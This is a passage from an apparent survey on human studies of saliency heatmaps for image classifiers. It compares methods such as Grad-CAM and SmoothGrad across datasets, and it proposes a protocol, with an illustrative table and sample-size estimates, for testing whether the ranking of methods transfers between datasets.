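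The last two columns follow from the first two, assuming that people's rates stay the same. Extremal Perturbation overtakes salient-object detection only because its users accept more answers. Datasets are therefore much easier to compare when the classifier is right equally often on both.

Whether heatmaps helped at all also depended on the dataset. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the unaltered photographs by how often each kind occurs, people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77% on ImageNet, compared with 80.79% for a simple rule that accepted every answer above a set confidence. People shown only the confidence score reached 84.79%, about half of that gain. On dogs, the rule scored 81.14%, and people scored lower with or without heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because most people know everyday objects but not dog breeds.

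They also tested whether automatic scores predicted which photographs people would judge correctly. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy had a small positive correlation with IoU (0.22) and with the pointing game (0.21). For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations with all the scores they tried were between −0.12 and 0.07. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of help, so the accuracy figures were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Still, these results don't justify replacing a new human study with IoU.

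### Six methods on three datasets

Colin and colleagues compared more saliency methods, using their task of learning to predict the classifier. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by backgrounds such as snow. Another separated two families of plants by their leaves, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. About 30 people tested each method on each dataset. A score of 1 means that the heatmaps helped no more than studying the photographs alone:

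| Saliency method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Occlusion covers parts of the photograph and records how the class score changes. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.13, so the methods' ranking on huskies and wolves did not predict their ranking on leaves. SmoothGrad was the only method that significantly helped people on both datasets. No method helped on the foxes, so the ranking there means little.

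The classifiers differed as well as the datasets, so the dataset may not account for all of the change. The purpose of the heatmap may also explain part of it. A coarse Grad-CAM patch is enough to show that a classifier relies on snow, but showing that it relies on leaf veins and edges requires a more detailed heatmap.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on foxes because they can show that the ears matter but not which ear shape indicates which fox. They measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked and found that heatmaps helped less when the areas looked more alike. They used only three datasets, so some other difference between the datasets could produce the same pattern. Comparing the highlighted areas before moving an interface is still worthwhile, because a form that records only the part will miss differences in shape.

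The guessing game that Lu and colleagues used gave a more encouraging result. It ranked four methods in the same order for food and animals, except that the bottom two swapped places. But two random orders of four methods would agree at least this closely one time in six. Kim and colleagues also used the HIVE tasks on both birds and everyday objects, but with only two kinds of heatmap.

### A protocol for testing transfer

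A direct test would use the same interface and saliency methods on two datasets with planted biases, and would measure label accuracy separately from the order of the methods:

1. Choose two datasets with the same number of classes, such as ten birds and ten vehicles, and crop the photographs so that the objects fill similar areas.
2. Plant the same kinds of bias in both, such as a stamp and a background. Balayn's ten bird species already have biases specific to each class, so they could provide the backgrounds for the birds.
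3. Train the same type of network on each dataset. Train a control network on photographs in which the cues are equally common in every class. Move the stamps to check that only the biased network relies on them.
4. Compute heatmaps with at least four saliency methods, and use the same rule for the cut-off throughout.
5. Recruit annotators from one pool and assign each at random to birds or vehicles. Change only the lists, the reference picture and the names in the questions.
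6. Measure label accuracy with artificial highlights. Place bright patches over known parts and pieces of background, so that the correct answer doesn't depend on a saliency method.
7. Compare the methods on real heatmaps. For each method, take the share of photographs in which annotators name the planted cue with the biased network, and subtract the share with the control network.

The invented results below show why the last two steps need separate reports. Only three methods appear, to keep the table short:

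| Measure | Birds | Vehicles, case A | Vehicles, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for artificial highlights | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Grad-CAM score | 50 points | 33 points | 30 points |
| SmoothGrad score | 40 points | 27 points | 45 points |
| RISE score | 20 points | 13 points | 25 points |

In case A, annotators struggle to label vehicles and every method loses a third of its score, but the ranking of the methods stays the same. The researcher should improve the form. In case B, annotators label vehicles as well as they label birds, but SmoothGrad overtakes Grad-CAM. A better form wouldn't change that, so the researcher should choose the saliency method again for vehicles.

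Three methods fall in the same order on two datasets by chance one time in six, four methods one time in 24, and five one time in 120. The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the order, because two nearly tied methods may swap places by chance. Checking whether a 10-point lead has disappeared takes about twice as many answers per method on each dataset as finding the lead, or almost 800 if accuracy is near 50%.

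Label accuracy takes less data to test. About 200 independent answers per dataset give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%. Finding no significant drop doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. Ruling out a drop of more than five points would take about 450 answers per dataset, even if the true accuracy were 90% on both.

Someone who only wants to label one new dataset can skip the comparison of methods and use the artificial highlights as a pilot. Collecting 200 answers would take annotators about nine hours at 2.8 minutes per image, the time SECA's crowd workers needed.
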